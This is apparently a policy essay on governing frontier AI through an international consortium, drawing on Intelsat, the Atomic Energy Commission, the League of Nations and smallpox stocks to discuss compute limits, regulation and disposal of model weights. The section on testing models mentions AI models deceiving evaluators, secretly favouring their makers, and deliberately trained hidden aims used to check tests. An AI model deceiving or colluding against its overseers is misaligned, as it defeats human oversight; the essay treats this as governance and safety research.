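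A treaty can use all three measures because they become available at different times. Inspectors can approve a compute budget before training starts. The budget should include reinforcement learning, which would narrow the gap Kaplan describes. Inspectors can check perplexity during pretraining, when an unexpectedly good score would show that the developer had found a better method. Capability tests come last, before anyone uses the model. A developer that crosses any one limit should have to stop until the evaluator has investigated. This would cause some needless delays, but a developer would have to evade three different kinds of measurement to exceed the limits unnoticed.

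### How Intelsat gave up its monopoly

Intelsat, the model for Forethought's plan, opened its field in stages. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) recounts that in 1962 the US Congress created a private company, COMSAT, to set up a global satellite system with other countries. Two years later, the United States, European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed interim agreements that established Intelsat. COMSAT managed Intelsat, whose system was meant to be the only global one.

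In Intelsat, the international satellite consortium, the United States began with 60.1% of the votes and could never fall below 50.5%. Important decisions also needed 12.5 percentage points from other members. For some of these, including budgets and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5 points if members hadn't agreed after 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan held 8.5 points between them, enough to pass these decisions with the United States, so European governments could delay them but not block them forever. A similar rule in an AGI consortium could keep one government from indefinitely blocking a higher compute cap, but it would also make the cap easier to raise when members disagreed about whether that was safe.

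The United States promised to renegotiate in return for terms that favoured it. The interim agreement set a target of a permanent replacement by the start of 1970, but negotiations began only in 1969 and the definitive agreements took effect in February 1973. Missing the target caused no legal crisis because the interim agreement remained in force until its replacement was ready. Forethought's AGI treaty copies the promise to renegotiate but does not keep the original agreement in force by default until a new one is ready.

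The United States kept its promise. The new agreements capped its vote at 40%, and COMSAT lost management of the system after a transition that ended in 1979. This is encouraging evidence that a dominant founder can give up control. But the United States had expected to lose influence, and sharing the system was part of its Cold War campaign to win over developing countries.

The definitive agreements also let members set up rival systems. Under Article XIV(d), a member that wanted its own satellites for international public communications had to consult Intelsat first, to make sure the satellites were technically compatible and to avoid "significant economic harm" to Intelsat. The Assembly of Parties, where each country had one vote, gave its findings only as recommendations. Domestic systems began to compete with Intelsat in the 1970s and regional ones in the 1980s.

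In 1984 President Reagan declared that separate international satellite systems were in the American national interest, and the private company PanAmSat launched its first satellite in 1988. Intelsat also opened its market with a rising cap. During the 1990s its members relaxed the economic test by raising in steps the amount of ordinary telephone traffic a rival could carry before they treated it as harmful. An AI treaty could use a rising cap without the economic test, which protected the monopoly's income. A similar test would let an AI consortium object to any competitor, since any competitor could reduce its income.

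Fibre-optic cables damaged the monopoly at least as much, by taking over much of Intelsat's telephone business. Competition forced Intelsat to cut its prices in rich countries, and because its rules barred price discrimination, it had to cut them in poor countries too. Developed countries saw little reason to keep supporting Intelsat once the Cold War was over. In July 2001 the members transferred the satellites to a private company.

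They kept a small intergovernmental body, the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization, to make sure the company kept serving every country, including poor ones with no other connection. The organization owned no satellites and relied on a contract with the company. The amended treaty guaranteed it at least twelve years, after which its members could vote to end it.

The comparison with AI is weakest on the most important point, because a satellite, unlike an AI model, couldn't be copied. A competitor needed a rocket, a place in orbit, radio frequencies and permission to operate in each country it served. Others could see it coming years ahead, and a government that changed its mind could refuse to license the ground stations. A rival satellite might also cost Intelsat money but couldn't endanger the world. Forethought acknowledges that AGI has higher stakes and greater military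 uses.

Intelsat's members also never had to establish that competitors were ready. They could relax the rules whenever competition or politics pushed them to, and correct any mistake later. Governments in an AGI consortium would face the same pressure from companies and from members that wanted to move faster. But if they gave in too early, a frontier model could be stolen from a developer with poor security in its first year.

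## Turning the developer into a licensing and safety regulator

Once companies and governments outside the consortium can train frontier models, someone has to license and inspect them, and stop them when necessary. The consortium is an obvious candidate, since the end of exclusivity would give it less reason to develop AI itself. Intelsat's members kept only a small body to supervise the company that took over its satellites, but a regulator of frontier AI would need much more power.

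### The case for conversion and the case against it

The consortium's engineers would be the only people with recent experience of building frontier models. Its inspectors would know the large data centres, and its records would show where the chips were and what they had been used for. Member governments would already have accepted its inspections, whereas a new body might have to negotiate for access. Converting the consortium into a regulator would also give its staff less reason to resist the end of exclusivity, because many could keep their jobs.

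The case against converting the consortium into a regulator is stronger if it keeps a development team. It would then decide whether rivals may compete with its own models, and applicants would have to show it their designs to get a licence. A consortium that certifies the end of its own monopoly has the same conflict of interest, but as a regulator it would face that conflict with every application.

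Closing the development team would solve only part of the problem, because the regulator's engineers would have invented the safety method that other developers had to use. They would have to judge companies' alternatives to their own work and, if the standard method turned out to have a flaw, admit that they had missed it for years. They could also be too lenient. After spending a decade preparing for the opening, they would want it to succeed and might hesitate to shut down the first licensed developers.

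### The Atomic Energy Commission

The United States has already converted a monopoly into a regulator, with poor results. In 1946 Congress gave the government a near-total monopoly on nuclear technology and created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) to run it. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010) explains that Congress opened the field to private companies in 1954 mostly because it feared that Britain and the Soviet Union would take the lead in civilian nuclear power. The 1954 law required the AEC to continue making weapons, promote commercial reactors and protect the public from those reactors' hazards, duties that "proved to be incompatible".

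Private companies could now own reactors, but the government still owned the fuel. The AEC leased it to them, and companies in its demonstration programme paid no lease charges for seven years. A 1964 law allowed private ownership of the fuel and made it compulsory for power reactors from mid-1973. An AI regulator could similarly begin by leasing chips to licensed developers. It could then stop a training run by taking the chips back, but it would lose lease income each time.

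The conflict between promotion and safety appeared almost immediately. In January 1956 a group of utilities applied to build an advanced type of reactor within 30 miles of Detroit. The AEC's outside safety advisers found "insufficient information" to be sure it could operate there without endangering the public. During the review, the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, told Congress he planned to attend the groundbreaking ceremony. The commissioners approved construction by three votes to one, on condition that the group resolve the safety questions before starting the reactor. They refused to give the advisers' report to the governor of Michigan. In 1966 two of the reactor's fuel assemblies melted, though no radiation escaped, according to *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation* (Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues, 2026).

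After the permit dispute, congressional staff considered splitting the AEC but advised against it, mainly because qualified people would be hard to recruit for a body that only regulated. Congress instead made the advisers' reports public and required hearings on every reactor. Much the same argument about scarce experts supports converting an AI consortium today. The argument may have been right in 1956, but Congress did not split the AEC for another 18 years.

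During the 1960s the AEC's licensing and inspection work grew sixfold while its staff grew by half, so each person had about four times as much to do. Longstreth and colleagues report that the average wait for a construction permit rose from 13 months in 1966 to 37 in 1970. Utilities complained about delays and critics about weak safety rules.

The AEC's handling of emergency cooling did even more damage. Its safety staff needed to know whether backup systems could stop a large reactor from melting if it lost its cooling water. The AEC had planned a test reactor for this, but it diverted money from that project to developing a new type of power reactor. In small experiments in 1970 and 1971, about 90% of the emergency water escaped without reaching the simulated core. That core was only nine inches long, so the results didn't prove that real systems would fail. But the AEC tried to keep the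 results from the public, and even from the congressional committee that oversaw the agency, partly to avoid slowing licensing.

By 1974, both supporters and critics of nuclear power wanted separate agencies to promote and regulate it, according to *Our History* by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission into the NRC and the Energy Research and Development Administration, which later became part of the Department of Energy.

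### After the split

The split gave safety officials the final say. Walker and Wellock judge that the NRC's decisions were less likely than those of the AEC's regulatory staff to be overridden for the sake of developing nuclear power. The 1974 law also gave the NRC its own research office, so regulators no longer had to rely on the developers' budget for safety experiments.

Attitudes changed more slowly. Four of the first five NRC commissioners had worked for or with the AEC. In March 1979, about half of a reactor's core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The presidential commission on the accident found that the NRC was "so preoccupied with the licensing of plants" that it had not put overall safety first. The NRC then stationed two inspectors at every plant and issued eight times as many fines in 1987 as in 1978.

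The industry soon complained about excessive regulation. In a study that utilities commissioned in 1994, 41% of the plant employees surveyed reported retribution from the NRC for refusing its requests. Three years later, Congress's auditors criticised the agency for tolerating declining performance at some plants. Longstreth and colleagues write that the NRC seemed "both captured and capricious" to Congress.

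The Trump administration blames regulation for the decline in reactor building. According to the Clean Air Task Force's *Actions to Address Executive Order 14300*, the administration's order on the NRC contrasts the 133 reactors authorised between 1954 and 1978 with the far smaller number authorised since. But construction costs had begun to rise sharply, and orders had slowed, before Three Mile Island. Splitting the Atomic Energy Commission may have slowed licensing, but we can't tell from these figures by how much.

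Separation also gave the NRC little protection from the president. *The transformation of the NRC* (Geiger, 2026) recounts that in June 2025 President Trump became the first president to dismiss a sitting commissioner. The Supreme Court has since affirmed the president's power to dismiss the heads of independent agencies. The NRC lost more than 500 of its roughly 2,800 staff in 2025, including many of its most senior experts. Its new chairman says the agency "will not be an impediment to nuclear deployment". A treaty could prevent any one government from dismissing an AI regulator's leaders, but a government with most of the chips could still refuse to obey them.

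### Converting the consortium

An AI consortium should separate its development arm from its regulator before the first licensed training run. The AEC began licensing private reactors about 20 years before Congress separated regulation from development. If the members want to keep a public developer, it should be a separate organisation that needs a licence like everyone else. Before the separation, the consortium could adopt Hastings-Woodhouse's proposal for a board of technical experts with legal authority to approve or reject new models. The AEC's safety advisers had no such authority, so the commissioners could overrule them.

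Military projects need the same rules as civilian ones. The NRC doesn't regulate defence nuclear facilities, according to its *Governing Legislation*. If an AI treaty had a similar exemption, a government could avoid the licensing system by calling its project military. Governments will resist inspections of military AI, but inspectors could at least check the size of the training runs and the security of the weights.

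The regulator has to employ some people who worked for the consortium, because it would otherwise have too few experts. It could appoint most of its leaders from outside the consortium and, for five years, bar former developers from ruling on alternatives to methods they had invented, though they could still give evidence. The consortium's models should leave commercial service before licensing begins, but the regulator could keep secure copies for testing.

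**The regulator should write its rules before the first application.** The AEC judged early reactors case by case because the technology was new and the designs varied. It also approved construction and operation separately, so it could let construction begin with safety questions unresolved. Starting to train an AI model that way would be riskier, because a thief can steal the model as soon as it exists. Developers should therefore have to present most of their safety case before training. Belfield suggests that regulators could eventually approve each frontier training run in advance, audit the data centre, and decide after independent tests whether to allow the model's release.

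The rules should allow safety methods other than the consortium's if developers can provide equally strong evidence. The rules should also change as little as possible during a run. At the Beaver Valley nuclear plant, the first reactor got its operating licence six years after its construction permit, while the second took 13 years, partly because requirements changed after Three Mile Island.

**The regulator should have independent funding.** Regulators that depend on application fees earn more by attracting applicants or by prolonging reviews, depending on how they charge. Longstreth and colleagues recommend reducing or ending the NRC's application fees and funding it from general government revenue, but that would make it more dependent on politicians. An AI regulator could instead collect a small levy on every advanced chip, at a rate fixed for several years, so its income wouldn't depend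 on how many licences it granted. Its income would rise with chip sales, so governments would need to cap it and keep the surplus.

The budget must also grow before the applications arrive. In the four-year opening schedule described earlier, the number of licensed developers rises from 3 to 24. If the regulator's staff grew by only half, as the AEC's did, each staff member would oversee more than five times as many developers.

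**The treaty should fix the regulator's powers.** Inspectors should have permanent offices at every frontier data centre and be able to examine training records without notice. Belfield describes a way to check some of those records remotely. An auditor sends coded challenges to randomly chosen chips, and a chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an undeclared run. The regulator should be able to suspend a run immediately, with an appeal afterwards. It should need stronger evidence to revoke a licence permanently, since it could otherwise destroy a company over a mistake.

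### Models for testing other models

The regulator can do most of its work without training a frontier model. It needs access to each applicant's weights and records, and enough chips to run the tests. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six calculations per weight for each token, while running a model takes about two. If a model has N weights and learned from D tokens, a test that processes T tokens therefore needs this share of the training compute:

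2NT/6ND = T/3D.

Testing a model on one token for every hundred used in training would take 1/300 of the compute used to train it. For a model trained at the schedule's fourth-year limit of 3.7 × 10^27 FLOP, that is about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. To test 24 such models in 60 days, the regulator would need about 57,000 chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, and more in practice because chips rarely run at full speed.

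The regulator would still need very capable models, because people can't read hundreds of millions of transcripts and a weak model might miss a stronger one's deception. Every licence could require the developer to lend the regulator its newest model. Models from at least three rival developers could then examine each application, in case one overlooked a flaw it shared with the applicant's model or secretly favoured its own maker. Applicants would worry about exposing their designs to rivals' models, so the regulator would have to run those models in an isolated data centre and then erase what they had learned.

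The regulator would also need models with known flaws to check whether its tests work. It could train a model well below the frontier to have a hidden aim, then ask testers to find it. Some dangers may appear only in larger models, so the regulator could also pay a licensed developer to produce a flawed version of an existing frontier model under guard. The NRC also uses other organisations' test facilities. *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026) says companies may support applications with data from demonstration reactors run by the Departments of Energy and War, but must identify differences that could affect safety. The AI regulator should control the money for such tests, to prevent a repeat of the AEC's diversion of funds.

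A large testing centre could become a frontier developer, because its 57,000 chips could train a model at the fourth-year limit in about two years. The treaty should therefore ban the regulator from selling access to models, using them to design more capable ones, or training anything stronger than the best licensed model. Inspectors who don't work for the regulator would have to check its chips too.

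### Founding a separate regulator on the first day

Governments could create a separate regulator alongside the consortium instead of converting the consortium into one. Belfield proposes an International AI Agency separate from the American-led partnership that would develop frontier AI. The agency would monitor national regulators and could support a rule that only countries with certified regulation may import advanced chips. But it would also promote AI research and access to AI, so it could face a milder version of the AEC's conflict.

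| | Converted consortium | Separate regulator from the first day |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Strong, but tied to the consortium's methods | Weaker at first, because both bodies need the same experts |
| Experience before opening | Building models and enforcing the ban | Inspecting the consortium and companies below the cap |
| Independence | Depends on a difficult separation | Written into the treaty, but at risk if the consortium controls the information |
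| Cost | Lower at first | Two organisations from the start |
| Likely failure | Favouring its own methods or former colleagues | Growing too close to the only frontier developer it inspects |

A separate regulator seems the better choice, provided it can inspect the consortium without asking permission. It would have years to practise before overseeing 24 developers, and could make its early mistakes while the ban still limited the damage. The independent evaluator that would already be testing the consortium's models could become this regulator. When the field opened, the consortium's inspectors and records could move to it, giving it most of the advantages of conversion without a development arm.

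This arrangement would give the evaluator an interest in opening the field, because it would gain staff and power when licensing began. The commission that certifies the release conditions should therefore remain separate from the evaluator. Recruiting inspectors would also be difficult, as it was for the AEC, because the best engineers might prefer building frontier models to inspecting them. Governments could pay inspectors as much as developers earn and let engineers spend a few years in each job, with a waiting period before they judged their former colleagues' work.

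## Dissolving the consortium and disposing of its assets

Once a separate regulator has the consortium's inspectors and records, the members can close the rest of the organisation. They then have to decide who gets its money, data centres and models, and whether to delete some of the models.

### How international organisations close

An international organisation can end because its treaty expires, its members vote to dissolve it, or a successor replaces it. None of these events settles who gets the property. International law has no equivalent of corporate bankruptcy law for winding up an organisation, so members have to negotiate a procedure or write one into the treaty. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, ending a treaty doesn't cancel existing rights and debts unless the parties agree otherwise. Creditors may still struggle to collect. When the International Tin Council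 ran out of money in 1985, its creditors sued the member governments, and Britain's highest court ruled that the governments weren't liable.

The last Assembly of the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, voted to close the League from 19 April 1946 except for the purpose of liquidation, according to the historian Mumby. It appointed a nine-member board to supervise the work. The UN in effect bought the League's fixed assets for over 46 million Swiss francs. Kahlert's *The League is dead, long live the United Nations* puts the valuation at about 47.5 million, including 38.5 million for buildings.

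The League of Nations transferred its property to the UN on 1 August 1946. Under the agreement in the UN General Assembly's *Transfer of the Assets of the League of Nations* (1946), the League listed its movable property and the UN checked the list. The UN also received the archives and took over the League's obligations as a landowner, such as those for underground mains. The UN General Assembly's *Transfer of Certain Functions, Activities and Assets of the League of Nations* (1946) dealt separately with the League's duties under other treaties, because those duties had to continue.

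According to Kahlert, the UN's expert spent almost a month verifying the furniture, typewriters and supplies, and found the list "as correct as they may be expected to be in the circumstances". That level of accuracy is enough for office equipment, but an inventory of model weights that missed one copy would be close to useless.

Unpaid contributions were a larger problem. They came to about 29.5 million francs in August 1946, more than half the value of the property, and 21 former members still owed 11.1 million the following April, according to *Board of Liquidation*. Some League members also hadn't joined the UN, and their shares of the property would be held until the board made arrangements with them, according to a report in the National Library of New Zealand. An AI consortium could set aside money this way for a country left out of its successor, but not model weights, because a working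 model can't be divided into shares.

The League's last three officials finished work on 25 October 1947, 18 months after the official closure. An American tax case was still unresolved, so a former official stayed on as liquidating agent and sent the final letter to the League's members in January 1948. Claims against an AI consortium could arrive much later, for example if a hidden flaw in one of its models caused harm after ten years. The treaty should keep a small legal body in existence to answer them.

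The European Coal and Steel Community (ECSC), a forerunner of the European Union, ended when its treaty expired. The treaty took effect on 23 July 1952 for 50 years, according to CVCE's *The expiry of the ECSC Treaty*. In the early 1990s, about a decade before expiry, governments settled on a plan for ending the ECSC. The ECSC's assets and liabilities passed to the European Community on 24 July 2002, the day after the treaty expired, and income from the assets was to pay for coal and steel research. Governments could change that purpose only by unanimous decision, according to the European Union's *Budgetary aspects of expiry*.

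The funds came to about €1.6 billion, but some borrowers still owed the Community money. EU Monitor describes a decision to keep reserves covering every outstanding loan that no member state had guaranteed. The European Parliament expects the last debts to be settled in August 2027, 25 years after the treaty expired.

### What an AGI consortium would own

Forethought's draft treaty gives the project ownership of its models and other intellectual property, but doesn't say who would own them after the project dissolves. Transferring those rights to a private company would require two-thirds of the votes. Destroying a model isn't on the draft's list of major decisions, so the United States could apparently order it alone.

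The weights are the hardest asset to dispose of.

| Option for the weights | Who gains | Main risk | Can governments undo it? | Can they verify it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer to a public successor | The successor's members | The successor gains the consortium's power without its safeguards | Only if the successor cooperates | They can check that it has the model, but not that nobody else kept a copy |
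| Sale | The buyer, and members who share the price | The buyer becomes the new leader | Hardly | As for transfer |
| Publication | Anyone with enough chips, including criminals | Users remove the safeguards | No | Yes |
| Sealed storage | Future researchers and defenders | Theft, or a host government that breaks the seal | Yes | For known copies |
| Destruction | People the model might have harmed | A hidden copy becomes the only one | No | For known copies |

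Sealed storage is the best choice for the strongest models at first because it leaves the other options open. It would also help governments respond to a theft, because defenders could study the sealed copy to find the stolen one's weaknesses. Destroying the official copy would prevent this and make the stolen copy more valuable.

Model weights, unlike most dangerous materials, can become harmless with age. If licensed developers have models that are just as capable and defenders have adapted to them, a sealed model is no longer worth stealing. The members could review each model every two years and stop guarding it once an evaluator found that it was no longer worth stealing.

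The other assets need different treatment.

| Asset | Sensible course | Who gains | Problem with the alternatives | Can governments undo or verify it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training methods | Transfer to the regulator, which shares them with licensed developers | Licensed developers | Sale favours one company, publication helps covert projects, and sealing or destroying the files doesn't make researchers forget | They can't recall the knowledge or check who has it |
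| Safety research | Publication after vetting | Every developer | Sale makes safety more expensive, and sealing or destruction forces others to repeat old mistakes | Irreversible but easy to verify |
| Chips and data centres | Sale in small lots | Buyers, and members who share the price | Transfer to one owner could create a new leader, while storing or scrapping the chips wastes them | Governments can buy chips back, and inspectors can count them |
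| Profits and equity | Payment of debts, then a reserve, then a payout | Creditors and shareholders | Transferring everything would make a successor financially independent of its members | Auditors can check, but recovering money is hard |
| User data | Return to users, then destruction | Users | A buyer could train on private conversations, publication would expose them, and stored data could be stolen | Irreversible, and verifiable only for known copies |
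| Staff knowledge | Jobs with the regulator or licensed developers | The new employers | Nobody can seal or erase what people know | Neither |
| AI systems others depend on | Temporary transfer to a supervised operator | Hospitals and other users | Sale lets an owner raise prices, publication exposes the weights, and sealing or destruction cuts users off | An operator can be replaced, and inspectors can check the service |

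AI systems that others depend on should have a separate closing date. A hospital that uses the consortium's model to read scans may need a year or more to test a replacement. The operator should not be allowed to improve the model in the meantime, because that would make the operator a frontier developer.

Dividing the assets would be difficult because the host countries would already have the data centres. Suppose the consortium has $600 billion worth of data centres and $200 billion in cash after paying its debts. The United States' 52% share would be worth $416 billion. If it kept the half of the data centres on its territory, worth $300 billion, it should receive only $116 billion in cash. The League valued its property at what it had cost. Chips lose value quickly, so this method would overcharge whoever kept them. The members should hire independent valuers and agree on a valuation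 date before they vote to close.

Some promises also have to outlast the consortium. Forethought's draft includes a promise to countries in good standing that nobody will use the project's AI to violate their sovereignty. If that promise ended with the consortium, those countries would lose it just when individual governments gained control of the technology.

### Split weights at closure

Forethought would encrypt the weights and divide them among nine founders, so that any six could unlock them together. Suppose each founder has a copy of the encrypted weights and one share of the key. Six founders could then give the model to a successor even if the other three objected, but if fewer than six agreed, the model would stay in sealed storage.

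Any four founders can destroy the model without a vote by erasing their shares of the key, because the remaining five can't recover it. Even if the members lawfully voted to destroy the model, it would remain recoverable if six founders secretly kept their shares.

A founder that leaves takes its share with it, and the treaty's voting rule soon stops matching the mathematics.

| Founders remaining | Votes needed for two-thirds | Shares needed to unlock | Refusals that prevent unlocking |
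|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| 8 | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| 7 | 5 | 6 | 2 |
| 6 | 4 | 6 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 6 | Impossible without a former member |

After two departures, five of the seven remaining founders could win a vote to unlock the model but lack the six key shares needed to do it. The founders can avoid this by issuing new shares after each departure, with a threshold that matches the new membership. Cryptographic methods exist for doing this without assembling the key, though six holders of old shares have to cooperate. After the first departure, at least four of the eight remaining founders must also erase their old shares. Otherwise, the founder that left could still combine its old share with five others and unlock the model.

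Splitting the key makes it easier to trust that a model is gone. If all nine founders promise to erase their shares, and each independently has a 20% chance of cheating, the chance that six or more keep theirs is about 0.3%. But a single unencrypted copy, made while the model was running, would defeat the arrangement. If 20 data centres had run the model and each independently had a 2% chance of having kept a copy, the chance that at least one copy survived would be about 33%.

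Witnesses who watch a drive being shredded can't tell whether somebody copied the model's weights from it earlier. The members could keep a cryptographic hash of the weights, a short code that identifies an exact copy, but a thief could defeat it by changing a single weight. Inspectors would therefore also need records of the model's behaviour, rewards for informants, and the right to search suspicious sites for years after the closure.

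### The smallpox virus stocks

After experts certified the eradication of smallpox, the virus remained in laboratory freezers. Since 1984 only two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, have had permission to keep it. WHO first recommended destroying the stocks in 1986, but the deadlines of 1993, 1999 and 2002 all passed without their destruction.

When WHO surveyed governments before the 1999 deadline for destroying the smallpox virus, 74 of the 79 that responded favoured destruction and only one opposed it. But the United States and Russia had the virus and didn't want to give it up. The World Health Assembly's *Smallpox eradication* (2002) authorised "further, temporary, retention" for research. In 2011 the Assembly put off setting a date for another three years, according to CIDRAP's *WHA delays decision on smallpox virus destruction* (2011). In 2024 it endorsed keeping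 the virus and planned another review for 2029 or sooner, according to WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)*.

The research has produced the first smallpox drug, tecovirimat, which American regulators approved in 2018, according to WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2019). Most of the advisory committee thought that developing more antiviral drugs still required live virus, but that developing vaccines beyond those already approved for study did not. A consortium that kept weights for research should likewise have to name the experiments that need them, since "research" alone could justify keeping them forever.

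In 2014, staff found 16 forgotten vials in an American facility, six of which contained live smallpox virus. One of the strains was previously unknown. WHO staff and other witnesses later watched the vials being destroyed, but nobody can show that no others exist.

Destroying every vial of smallpox virus wouldn't remove the danger. WHO warns that scientists could recreate the virus from public information with common laboratory procedures, and researchers have already made its relative horsepox from scratch. WHO forbids laboratories outside the two authorized repositories from holding more than 20% of the virus's genetic code. An AI regulator could similarly limit who holds the complete set of the consortium's training methods, because someone with those methods and enough chips could rebuild a destroyed model.

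The smallpox case is a reason to be careful about where sealed weights are stored. If one government has the only copy, that government can ignore a vote to destroy it. Split keys would reduce this power, provided no government also had an unencrypted copy. The members could also agree to destroy the model after a fixed period unless two-thirds voted to keep it, though the smallpox deadlines suggest that such an agreement may not be enough.

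### Inspecting and paying for what remains

WHO inspects both smallpox laboratories every two years, sending the same international team to both in each round. But WHO's *Biosafety inspection reports* lists no inspection in Russia between February 2019 and October 2023. A thief could copy model weights in hours, so a vault holding the weights would need constant monitoring, tamper-evident seals, and surprise inspections. The inspectors should come from several countries and include some who never worked for the consortium.

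International inspections can continue after a country leaves the organization that conducts them. The United States completed its withdrawal from WHO on 22 January 2026 (CDC, *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal*, 2026). Senator Kaine's office (2026) warned in a letter that leaving increased biosecurity risks. WHO still inspected the American laboratory that spring and found nothing that needed immediate correction (WHO, 2026). An AI treaty should nevertheless make the right to inspect sealed weights independent of membership, so that inspections don't depend on a departing government's goodwill.

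A departing member may also leave its bills unpaid. WHO's rules require a country to settle its debts before it leaves, but the United States left owing money, according to CIDRAP's *US formally withdraws from World Health Organization, leaving debt*. The consortium should therefore collect the money for guards, inspectors and pensions while it still has profits to withhold from members.

However, a fund can run out. The coal and steel research programme had an annual budget of €111 million, about 7% of the original €1.6 billion. The Council of the EU (2026) blames low interest rates for the fund's falling income, and because of investment losses in 2022 and 2023, the fund had to sell assets to pay for all its new research in 2024 and 2025. Eurometal's *Council of the EU publishes overhaul of Research Fund* reports a June 2026 decision to extend the programme to 2034 with up to €120 million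 a year. Whatever remains will go into the 2034 allocation, according to the European Parliament.

A weights vault would still need guards when the money was gone, whereas coal and steel researchers can look for other grants. If guarding and inspecting the vault cost $300 million a year and the fund earned 2% above inflation, it would need $15 billion to last indefinitely. A fund with the same return that paid out 7% of its original value each year would be empty in about 17 years.

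### Employing and binding former staff

When the League closed, most officials whose work moved to the UN became UN officials, and many kept the same desks, Mumby writes. The pension fund continued, and staff who lost their jobs got compensation based on length of service, according to the National Library of New Zealand. But only 20 officials were left at the start of 1947, and the shortage slowed the remaining work. An AI consortium should pay its security staff and record-keepers to stay until inspectors have accounted for every known copy of the weights.

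Hausenloy and colleagues would require scientists to sign non-disclosure agreements, backed by penalties that include prison, in addition to the non-compete clauses in their contracts. Dissolution would remove the employer that could enforce these contracts. Before the consortium closes, its members should transfer the contracts to the regulator and write the duty of secrecy into national law.

Secrecy should last as long as the methods are dangerous. The non-compete clauses should stop applying to licensed developers once they may do frontier work, because they will need people who know the consortium's safety method. The clauses could continue for unlicensed employers, but governments would have to pay the researchers they kept out of work. Paying 2,000 researchers $500,000 a year for five years would cost $5 billion, which is little compared with the damage a covert project could do with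 their help. Researchers could still escape these contracts by moving to a country that refused to enforce them.
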